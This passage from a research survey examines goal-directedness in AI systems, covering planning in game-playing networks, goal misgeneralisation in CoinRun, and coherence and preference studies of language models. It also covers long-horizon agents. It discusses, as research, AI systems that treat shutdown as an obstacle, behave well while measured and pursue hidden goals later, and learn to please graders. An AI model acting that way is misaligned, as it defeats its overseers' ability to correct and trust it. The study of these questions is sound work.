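Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a real example of Hubinger's mesa-optimisers. Whether they are right depends on what counts as representing an objective, which Ngo had found unclear. The path channels record both the route and how promising it is, and no part of the network represents the goal alone. The values also differ from the training reward, which had a small penalty for every step, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes only because it connects to the target first, and the researchers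 used this to make the agent take the longer one.

These results support Ngo's prediction, but only for small networks in games that heavily reward planning. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

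Leela Chess Zero is a chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied its network with the search removed. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move.

The network processes information about each square separately, so researchers can interfere with one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activity for one square with activity from a slightly altered position. When they did this to the square where the third move would end, in one of the later layers, the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding those directly involved in the first move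 or the alteration, the most sensitive one in each puzzle produced an average fall of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. The network was therefore using information about a move it had not yet made. A probe could identify that move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

Following one line of play is a limited kind of planning. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network also represents the fifth move and, weakly, the seventh. He then examined 609 puzzles with two first moves that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the later part of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as expected if it was comparing the two. Cruz cautions that sophisticated pattern matching might produce the same results.

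Leela is a poorer test of Ngo's prediction than the Sokoban agent, because its network learned to imitate moves chosen by a search. The network may have learned to look ahead because the search it imitated did so.

The network doesn't always use what it computes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reads off the move the network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. It collects 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the last. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these cases. Most of the correct moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves.

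The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they shifted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 it had previously solved. The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes, because the search the network learned to imitate would have strongly favoured the correct move in almost all of them.

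The network even contained the information it needed to choose correctly. In 97% of the puzzles, when shown the resulting positions, it gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it had chosen. Looking one move ahead and comparing these estimates would almost always have led it to prefer the correct move, making it more coherent by bringing its choices into line with its estimates.

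### Skill without the intended goal

The chess network sometimes fails to make the winning move. An agent can also act with great skill towards something its designers never intended. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the far right. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place.

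In the new levels, the agents could still avoid the obstacles, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level, so their skill had carried over without the intended goal. They could not have learned the difference between "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" from the training rewards, because both had always earned the same amount.

Moving the coin during training makes the two rules earn different scores. If the coin is worth 10 points and is always at the end, both rules earn 10 points per level. Suppose the designers move it in a fifth of the levels, and an agent that runs to the end misses it in half of those. That agent averages 9 points, so training will favour going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that agents ignored the coin less often when they had trained with more varied positions. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*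 (2022), and found that agents learned to collect the coin wherever it was, even when its position in training varied only within the last 20% of the level.

Designers can't always vary the training in this way, because they may not know which two goals the agent could confuse. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained only with the coin at the end, then learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn in the new levels without any information about rewards. Without rewards, such levels can reveal that the coin and the end are different things, but not which one the designers wanted. The learning algorithm therefore needs some other basis for favoring the coin.

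It is less clear what the original agents were pursuing. Their behaviour shows that it was not the coin, but it may not have been the end of the level either, since a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behaviour. As with the rats, telling these apart would take a further test, such as moving the end of the level.

### Which traits the programs have

The table applies Ngo's six traits to the four programs. The entries are judgements, and "not shown" means that these experiments do not settle whether the program has the trait.

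| Trait | AlphaGo Zero | Sokoban agent | Leela's network without search | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Very strong; it searches many continuations | Clear; changing its plans changes its route | Partial; it represents several future moves | Not shown |
| Consequentialism | Strong; estimated results decide its moves | Partial; it drops blocked routes but ignores length | Partial; a preference for safe moves can win | Not shown; habit is possible |
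| Scale | One game | One puzzle | One game | One level |
| Coherence | High; the search settles disagreements | Fairly high; one route suppresses others | Lower; late layers override good moves | Not shown |
| Flexibility | High within fixed rules | Moderate; it replans when walls appear | Not shown; it treats each position afresh | Copes with new levels but not a moved coin |
| Self-awareness | None evident | Minimal | None evident | None evident |

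AlphaGo Zero's scale is small because every outcome it can consider is a position on a Go board. Within the game, it is far-sighted compared with most Go players, since it estimates the final result, which may be hundreds of moves away. But if someone were about to unplug the computer mid-game, its search would not include this possibility, and none of its available moves could prevent it.

The Sokoban agent comes slightly closer to self-awareness, because it controls a character in the puzzle and represents where that character will go and which boxes it will push. However, Bush and colleagues found that the agent still planned routes for the boxes when they removed the character from the level, so it can apparently work out how the boxes should move without representing anything that could push them.

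## Coherence and intelligence in language models

Leela's chess network plays well, but it sometimes chose moves that it had scored lower than others. Many worries about advanced AI depend on the assumption that such conflicts disappear as systems become more intelligent, until a system uses all its abilities to pursue one goal. The evidence from language models is mixed. Larger models have more consistent preferences in some experiments, but their mistakes are not reliably more consistent.

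### The hot mess hypothesis

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". People are very intelligent, but they pursue conflicting goals and often sabotage themselves. Complex systems are also harder to control than simple ones, so it should be harder to make a more intelligent system act only in pursuit of a single goal.

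To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. The entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other, and this held for living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike.

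This is weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges. It consists of the opinions of a few acquaintances with similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken complicated aims for incoherence. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand fewer of the crow's actions.

The question about coherence also had several parts, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on both, but a well-run charity with many different projects might do badly on the first and well on the second.

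Less coherent systems can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effectiveness is roughly a system's total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. In a made-up example, an animal with an ability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while a company with an ability of 1,000 that applies only 30% has an effectiveness of 300. *Notes on “The hot mess theory of AI misalignment”* therefore recommends asking how much a system influences its environment instead of how coherent it is.

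### Measuring the consistency of errors

Sohl-Dickstein later worked on a study that replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their error into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers spread around their own average:

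error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 100, and one model always answers 110. Its bias is 10, so its bias² is 100, its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. A second model answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Its average is right, but every answer is 10 away from that average, so its variance is 100. Both models have a squared error of 100, but the second model's error-incoherence is 1.

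Multiple-choice answers have no numerical average, so the researchers treated each answer as a set of probabilities. The error-incoherence value depends on how these probabilities are compared with the right answer. A model that picks one of four options at random has an error-incoherence of 0.5 with squared differences, but about 0.93 with the study's main method, which uses logarithms. Both methods gave similar trends, so the trends are more informative than any particular value.

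Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which all write out their reasoning before they answer. These models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The models answered difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. They also worked as agents on SWE-bench, a set of problems in real software, where the researchers recorded which automatic tests each solution passed. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

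### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was the study's most consistent result, but models also reason for longer on harder questions. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

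*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* points out that this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model inconsistent. On many questions, a long argument might support more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case the difference would come from the questions. A model might also reason for longer on the attempts where it is unsure.

Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more opportunity to correct mistakes. Averaging several answers reduced it more. For example, if bias² and variance are both 1, error-incoherence is 0.5. Averaging four independent answers reduces the variance to 0.25 and leaves the bias unchanged, so error-incoherence falls to 0.2. Averaging is hard when a model acts in the world, because it often can't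 undo one action and try another.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. For example, suppose a small model has a bias² of 8 and a variance of 2, and a large one has 1 of each. The large model's total error is a fifth as big, but its error-incoherence is 0.5 instead of 0.2, because bias fell faster than variance.

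People disagree about how to summarise these results. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's summary emphasised the cases where larger models were more incoherent. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. One of the researchers replied that two of the three kinds of evidence about intelligence clearly favoured the hypothesis. But those two were the original survey and an experiment with very small networks, while the evidence from language models was mixed. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

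### Training networks to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues used small networks to test whether a system learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface shaped like a long, narrow bowl. They trained networks of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each of the program's steps. Then they let each network take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

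Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out long sequences of actions reliably.

Variance has a different meaning here because it came only from differences between starting points. The networks always took the step with the highest predicted probability, so a network given the same starting point twice would have taken the same path both times.

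RobertM also questions whether the bias shows that a network is aiming at another point. A small network may stop far from the minimum because it can't follow the path there. A commenter on RobertM's post replied that the result is still some evidence, though of debatable strength, that networks learn the right target first.

### Inconsistent errors and the absence of a goal

Error-incoherence can't distinguish noisy execution from the lack of a stable goal. If one archer aims at the same target every time with shaky hands and another picks a new target for each arrow, their arrows could have the same bias and variance. The study's tasks leave both possibilities open for language models. A model that gives five different answers to a science question may be trying to find the right one each time.

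Scattered errors in a capable system are still some evidence that it isn't skilfully pursuing a wrong goal. The commenter who defended the small-network result argued that a very capable system with a fixed wrong goal would usually fail consistently, because it could identify what served that goal and would do it. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is an example of consistent failure.

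This inference depends on the system showing its goal during the test. RobertM worries about a system that behaves well while researchers measure it and pursues another goal later. The researcher who replied said such a system would count as biased, since it would consistently achieve something its developers did not want. That is true once the system acts on its hidden goal, but before then researchers would see only its ordinary mistakes, which could have high variance.

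RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would make hardly any errors, but nearly all of its error would come from variance. RobertM thought this would be much better than the reverse, because any unintended goal would probably differ from one attempt to the next. However, the measure leaves out how consistent a model is when it succeeds. A model that always did 99 out of 100 tasks correctly but gave varying answers on the last would have high error-incoherence, even though we would normally call its behaviour very coherent.

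Variation isn't always a mistake either. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, so a measure that compared each move with a single right answer would count good play as incoherent. Conversely, a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. One of the researchers accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency", but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

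*The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes experiments that could separate some of the possible causes of a model's failures. Researchers would first repeat the goal or safety information just before the model acts. If the model then acted correctly, it had probably lost track of that information during a long task. If repeating it did not help, they could give the model an easy way to ask for facts it lacked. Only the failures that remained would suggest a problem with the model's values. These experiments would also help show whether a model uses the goal to choose its actions, because a reminder can help only a model that already does.

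### Consistent preferences in larger models

Another way to study coherence is to test whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options reversed, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

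The researchers then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. They assumed that the utility of each outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 0.6, and the model should choose *x* about 73% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until they match the model's choices as well as possible. The researchers tested the result on how well it predicted the model's preferences.

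These predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also chose more decisively and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. For the largest models, less than 1% did.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities guide decisions. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as an expected utility maximiser would. Developers had presumably not intended some of the preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

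### Whether one ranking is enough

Fitting a utility function treats inconsistent choices as random noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may instead have several rankings and use different ones on different occasions. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. Its overall preferences will then form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent, because it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

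Chawla and colleagues had seven models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill. If noise were the only source of inconsistency and every item had the same amount of it, a model that chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and option order fixed.

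This result does not entirely contradict Mazeika and colleagues, whose formula allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with variances of 0.02, 0.02 and 4. The model will choose A over B 99% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, but A over C only 69% of the time. This breaks the rule even though the model has a single ranking. Noise of this kind can't produce a true cycle, but Chawla and colleagues found some cycles too. One model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

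Allowing for several rankings often improved predictions of the models' choices. The number needed varied a lot by model and subject. One ranking was enough to explain Gemma 4 31B's choices about whom the car should kill, while almost five were needed for the smaller DeepSeek-R1 14B. But explaining Gemma's choices between jokes took about three. A model can therefore have consistent preferences on one subject and not on another.

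Numerical judgments provide a stricter test. If someone would pay £8 for a mug and £5 for a pen, they should want £3 in return for swapping the mug for the pen. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) tested models on questions like this and concluded that no single utility function fits their answers well. But the models were estimating what another person would pay, so uncertainty about that person may explain the inconsistency.

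### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed the earlier result with seven newer models. A fitted utility function correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. The outcome ranked high in the model's own preferences in one version and low in the other.

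Other language models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. They chose the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The models that wrote the texts were capable of better work. When the researchers simply urged them to make a strong effort, the judges chose the resulting text 76.8% of the time.

Like rats that keep pressing a lever for devalued food, the models wrote roughly as well for outcomes they ranked low as for those they ranked high. But when success would fund something harmful, the judges chose the text over one written with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused.

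Part of the problem may be that researchers ask models to state their preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) instead infers preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain results. These inferred preferences described models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. A model might therefore act on consistent preferences that differ from those it reports.

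### Several kinds of coherence

A person can have consistent preferences and still make inconsistent errors. Someone may rank ten cities in the same order every time, but get a different wrong total each time they add up a long column of figures. Someone else may make consistent errors, such as always forgetting to carry the one, and still have inconsistent preferences, such as preferring restaurant A to B, B to C, and C to A.

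The two main studies also treated randomness differently. When Mazeika and colleagues tested their utility functions, they counted an outcome that the model chose 60% of the time as the preferred one. A function could therefore predict every preference correctly even if 40% of the individual answers went the other way. Hägele and colleagues measured this variation between attempts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes both preferences and randomness in one model of choice, in which higher utility makes an option more likely to be chosen but the decision-maker sometimes picks at random. This lets researchers estimate the two separately.

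Task length may also matter. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to answer with a single letter, whereas error-incoherence was highest after long reasoning or many actions. On easy questions, which needed little reasoning, larger models were more consistent in both studies.

| Kind of coherence | What a researcher would check | Evidence on more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | Whether choices fit one ranking | Mazeika and colleagues found more consistency in larger models; Chawla and colleagues found that one ranking is often not enough |
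| Consistent errors | Whether repeated failures at a task are alike | More alike on easy questions; no reliable improvement on hard ones |
| Preferences that guide action | Whether the system works harder for outcomes it ranks higher | Zhou and Ackerman found no effect on writing, but did not compare models by size |
| Unity of the whole system | Whether all its parts work towards the same end | Only the opinions in Sohl-Dickstein's survey, which suggest less unity |

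Ngo's trait of coherence is closest to the last of these, which is also the hardest to measure. This kind of coherence can mean two things. A commenter on RobertM's post distinguishes "relative coherence", how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could, from "absolute coherence", how much the system can coordinate. Google probably had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can now coordinate far larger projects.

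A profile with a single entry for coherence would hide these differences. Zhou and Ackerman's models would score high if the entry meant consistent preferences, but low if it meant working harder for preferred outcomes. One entry might still be enough if the different kinds of coherence were usually correlated, but we can't tell from these studies, because they measured each kind in different models and on different tasks. Researchers could test this by giving models of several sizes both the forced choices and the long tasks, and checking whether the models with the most consistent preferences also make the most consistent errors.

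## Language-model agents on long tasks

Language models' mistakes become less consistent over long chains of reasoning or action, but developers want agents that can work for hours without help. Some researchers argue that an agent can't become good at long tasks without also behaving as if it wants the result. If this behavior also extends beyond the task, the traits of goal-directedness occur together, and a profile of separate traits would add little to a single score for the most capable systems.

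### The package argument

Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, made this argument in 2023 in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. At the time, AI systems were poor at long tasks such as large engineering projects and showed few signs of wanting anything. Soares considers these two facts more or less the same.

He uses "want" in a behaviourist sense, to describe only what a system does. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it threw out the oranges someone had put in it, fetched apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably say it had a goal, whatever was happening inside it. The argument has five steps.

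1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that turned to a new target at every obstacle would rarely finish. A system that finishes reliably must keep returning to some target.
3. Returning to a target despite obstacles is wanting, in the behaviourist sense. A system that can finish long tasks therefore wants something.
4. The target may differ from the one that developers trained the system on or asked it to pursue. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people invented birth control, because what they had been pursuing was good meals, warmth and company.
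5. After training, the system goes on pursuing its own target as it takes on harder problems. If people try to shut it down, it treats them as one more obstacle. This step moves from persistence within a task to goals beyond it.

Soares says the link between long tasks and wanting feels almost tautological. The first three steps follow closely from his definition, but the fifth needs more than that. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new system by Monday. A server fails and a password expires, and the agent works around both. If the company cancels the move on Sunday, we can't tell from the first three steps whether the agent will stop. An agent that wants the records moved might resist, while one that wants to follow its current instructions would stop, and either could have dealt with the server and the password equally well.

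Critics of the argument objected that if an AI wants whatever its prompt asks for, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Defenders answered that such a system still wants something, and that whether people can control what it wants is a separate question. This reply defends the argument's third step but not its fifth.

In a critical review published with the post, the reviewer accepts that persistence and long-task ability are two descriptions of one thing, and adds that the lack of this ability disappoints investors and reassures people worried about AI for the same reason. But the reviewer sees several ways to avoid the conclusion. A system might also want to act with integrity, and this could override its other wants when they conflict, as it can in people. Its wants might take a form that never makes turning against people look attractive. Developers could also keep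 people involved in long tasks instead of building systems that finish them alone.

Ngo's claim that agency develops only if training selects for it suggests another reason why an agent might have some traits of goal-directedness without others. Training on long tasks selects for persistence, because agents that give up earn less reward, but it selects for concern about what happens after the task only if that concern improves the agent's score. Ngo later doubted that developers could train agents to be highly competent over long periods without also instilling long-term goals.

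### Task length and other meanings of "long-horizon"

Researchers use "long-horizon" loosely. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from how much text a model can take in at once and from whether a system remembers anything between steps or sessions. The package argument requires further distinctions, which the table illustrates with the customer records.

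| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | How many decisions or actions a task requires | Moving the records takes 400 actions |
| Task time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a fixed success rate | The agent succeeds at half of all tasks that take a person eight hours |
| Planning | Whether the agent considers several sequences of actions before acting | It compares moving all the records at once with moving them in batches |
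| Keeping to the goal | Whether the agent goes on working towards the goal it has | After 300 actions, it is still moving records and not redesigning the forms |
| Scale | How distant an effect can be and still change the agent's choices | It cares whether anyone can read the records in ten years |

Task length and task time horizon can differ. Translating a long manual might take a person two weeks but involve few decisions that depend on earlier ones, while tracing a missing payment might take twenty minutes and require a dozen such decisions.

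An agent's task time horizon depends on its harness as well as its model. The harness is the software that carries out the model's actions, stores its notes and retries steps that fail. Chen and colleagues report that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness. A company can therefore lengthen the tasks an agent completes without any training that might give the model new goals. This is compatible with the third step of the package argument, because the model and harness together would still be more persistent, but it shows that the persistence need not be in the model.

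### What a task time horizon measures

The evaluation organisation METR has tracked task time horizons across generations of models. Chen and colleagues describe the growth as roughly exponential but do not treat it as a law. Tasks are hard to compare across generations, and the time a person needs for a benchmark task may be a poor guide to messier work. Benchmarks can also exaggerate success. Hägele and colleagues used SWE-bench, a set of software problems, but a substantial share of the reported solutions to it passed because the tests were weak or the answers had leaked into the training data.

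Even an accurate figure doesn't show why an agent has improved. Suppose an agent makes *m* serious mistakes per hour of human working time, at a steady rate, and recovers from a share *r* of them. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is e^(−*m*(1 − *r*)*t*), so its time horizon at a 50% success rate is

H = ln 2 / (*m*(1 − *r*)).

If the agent makes 0.35 mistakes an hour and recovers from 80% of them, H is 9.9 hours. If it learns to recover from 90%, H doubles to 19.8 hours. H also doubles if the agent instead makes half as many mistakes and still recovers from 80% of them. Soares has better recovery in mind, while making fewer mistakes may just be greater skill. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give different agents the same obstacles and see which agents get past them.

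The time horizon also depends on the required success rate. In this model, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 19.8 hours succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 6.4 hours, and at least 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 17 minutes.

### Agents that commit too early

Agents can fail at long tasks because they plan badly, even if they keep pursuing the goal throughout. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, it has to go from the film to the director and then to a city. The agent knew where every link led, and there was always a route to the answer.

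One study compared three ways of choosing a route. An agent could take whichever link looked best at the time, keep several promising routes open, or simulate what would follow from each link before choosing. As questions required more steps, accuracy fell quickly with the first two methods and more slowly with simulation.

Most failures began with an early mistake, when the agent followed a link that looked good but led away from the answer. All three methods did about equally well when the researchers forced the agent to take a correct first step, but all three failed after a forced misleading one. Agents that did not look ahead usually went wrong within the first few steps and rarely recovered.

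Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate score can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose link A has a score of 2 and link B has a score of 1, but A leads to a dead end and B leads to a reward of 1,000. An agent that goes by the scores takes A, however large the reward behind B. Keeping several routes open doesn't help if enough dead ends score higher than B. Looking one step ahead can be enough to avoid this mistake.

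The proof covers only systems whose scores don't account for future rewards. If B's score already reflected the reward of 1,000, taking the highest-scoring link would be the right choice. Language models may not be such systems, because they can discuss later consequences in their written reasoning, and some game-playing networks have learned to look ahead internally. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so they are not evidence about how well today's best agents plan.

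Wang and colleagues' remedy was to add a tree search similar to AlphaGo Zero's. With the search, the small model often did better than GPT-4o reasoning step by step. This result is more relevant to whether the traits are separable, because the search improved the agent's planning without retraining the model or giving it a new goal.

### Goal drift

An agent can also start with a good plan but gradually stop pursuing its goal, which researchers call goal drift. Chen and colleagues list it as a typical failure on long tasks, along with losing track of earlier decisions and declaring a half-finished job complete.

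Similar behaviour can have different causes. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a program run faster, and 200 actions later it is renaming variables. The harness may have left the instruction out when it summarised the earlier work, so the agent no longer knows its goal. The agent may wrongly believe that new names will make the program faster. Or it may know the goal but have become absorbed in a subtask, like Shallice and Burgess's patients on their errands. Researchers could start by asking the agent what its goal is, as in Duncan's studies of goal neglect. An agent that answers correctly and then goes back to renaming variables has not simply forgotten its goal.

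Arghal and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant object could distract GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from reaching a target square in a grid. When the agent needed a key to open a door on its route, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It still reached the target in 98.9% of these attempts. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

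Everitt and colleagues disrupted their agents more. In one task, an agent had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the update after each action had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still came close to using their full abilities. These results are evidence that language models don't lose their goal at the first disturbance, but the tasks were much shorter than a day's work.

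Between tasks, an agent may have no goal of its own to drift from. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) conclude from a literature review that most current systems rely on people for goals and do not keep stable goals from one interaction to the next. Such an agent could be very persistent within each task and still not support the fifth step of the package argument. A goal could outlast the task only if the agent's stored notes carried it forward or training built it into the model.

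### Looking for plans inside an agent

The grid experiments also tested how much of its route the model had worked out before moving. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on 3,000 routes to predict the agent's next ten moves from the model's internal activity. The probe predicted all ten at once, so it could not use its earlier predictions to work out the later ones. The researchers did this just before the model began its written reasoning and again just after it finished.

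| Moves the probe had to get right | Probe's accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| First move, before reasoning | 41.5% | 25% |
| First move, after reasoning | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves, before reasoning | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| First seven moves, before reasoning | 3.8% | 0.006% |

The model's activity therefore contains information about its next move, and contains more after reasoning. When predicting five or more moves, the probe did better with activity from before the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the overall route to the next move. The model's internal map of the grid also became harder to read after reasoning, with the accuracy of a separate probe falling from 75% to 60%.

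Chance is a low baseline for the five-move result because it assumes that each move is guessed independently, whereas routes through a grid often continue in a straight line. A probe might detect only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, and always predict that the agent will keep going the same way. If the agent repeated its previous move 65% of the time, this probe would get all five moves right in 0.415 × 0.65^4, or 7.4%, of cases. A probe could therefore reach the reported accuracy without detecting a five-move plan.

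There is also little evidence that the decoded information controls the agent. When the researchers changed the model's internal activity to represent a different position for the agent or the target, its choices changed only if they edited every layer at once. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, Bush and colleagues could often redirect the agent by changing the plan they had found.

The grid model may not need a detailed internal plan, because it reasons again before every move. An agent can also write its plan down and consult it later. Success on a long task is therefore weak evidence of long plans inside the model.

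### Using abilities to the full

If goal-directedness is a single quantity, it should be distinguishable from ability and appear across different tasks. Experiments by Everitt and colleagues provide the best evidence of this for language models. Their score compares each model's result with what that model could achieve, so a weak model that uses all of its ability can score higher than a strong one that uses only part. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, and random choices give an average height of 15 cm. A strong model that could reach 20 cm but averages 17 cm scores 0.4, while a weak model that could reach only 16.5 cm and averages that height scores 1.

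Two further tests ranked the models in much the same order as the four main tasks, except for a few Gemini models. In one, a tower collapsed as the model built it, and the researchers recorded how far the model got in rebuilding it. In the other, they counted how many measurements a model took before settling on an estimate of a block's height. The models' raw performance correlated only weakly with this ranking, so the score did not simply measure ability.

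Everitt and colleagues also found that having more text to keep track of did not explain why models did worse on the larger tasks. When they told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved, and when they told it that its answer didn't matter, the towers got worse. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what it could have achieved.

The stable ranking is less surprising given that the main tasks overlap. Two of them involve measuring blocks, and three involve choosing how to divide blocks between towers. A model that measured carelessly would lose points on both measuring tasks even if it was diligent about everything else. The collapsing tower is a more independent test. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, as most of the best current models do, because these often invented the environment's replies.

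A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and a model that takes one measurement per block could be pursuing brevity consistently. Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully models pursue the goal in the prompt. Their results support the idea of a common trait of effort and persistence on assigned tasks, at least for tasks involving blocks. They don't show whether models that score high on this trait also plan further ahead, care about more distant effects or have goals of their own.

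### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning might give a model a goal that it carries from task to task. Developers have the model attempt many tasks, and an automatic grader scores each attempt. The model could learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

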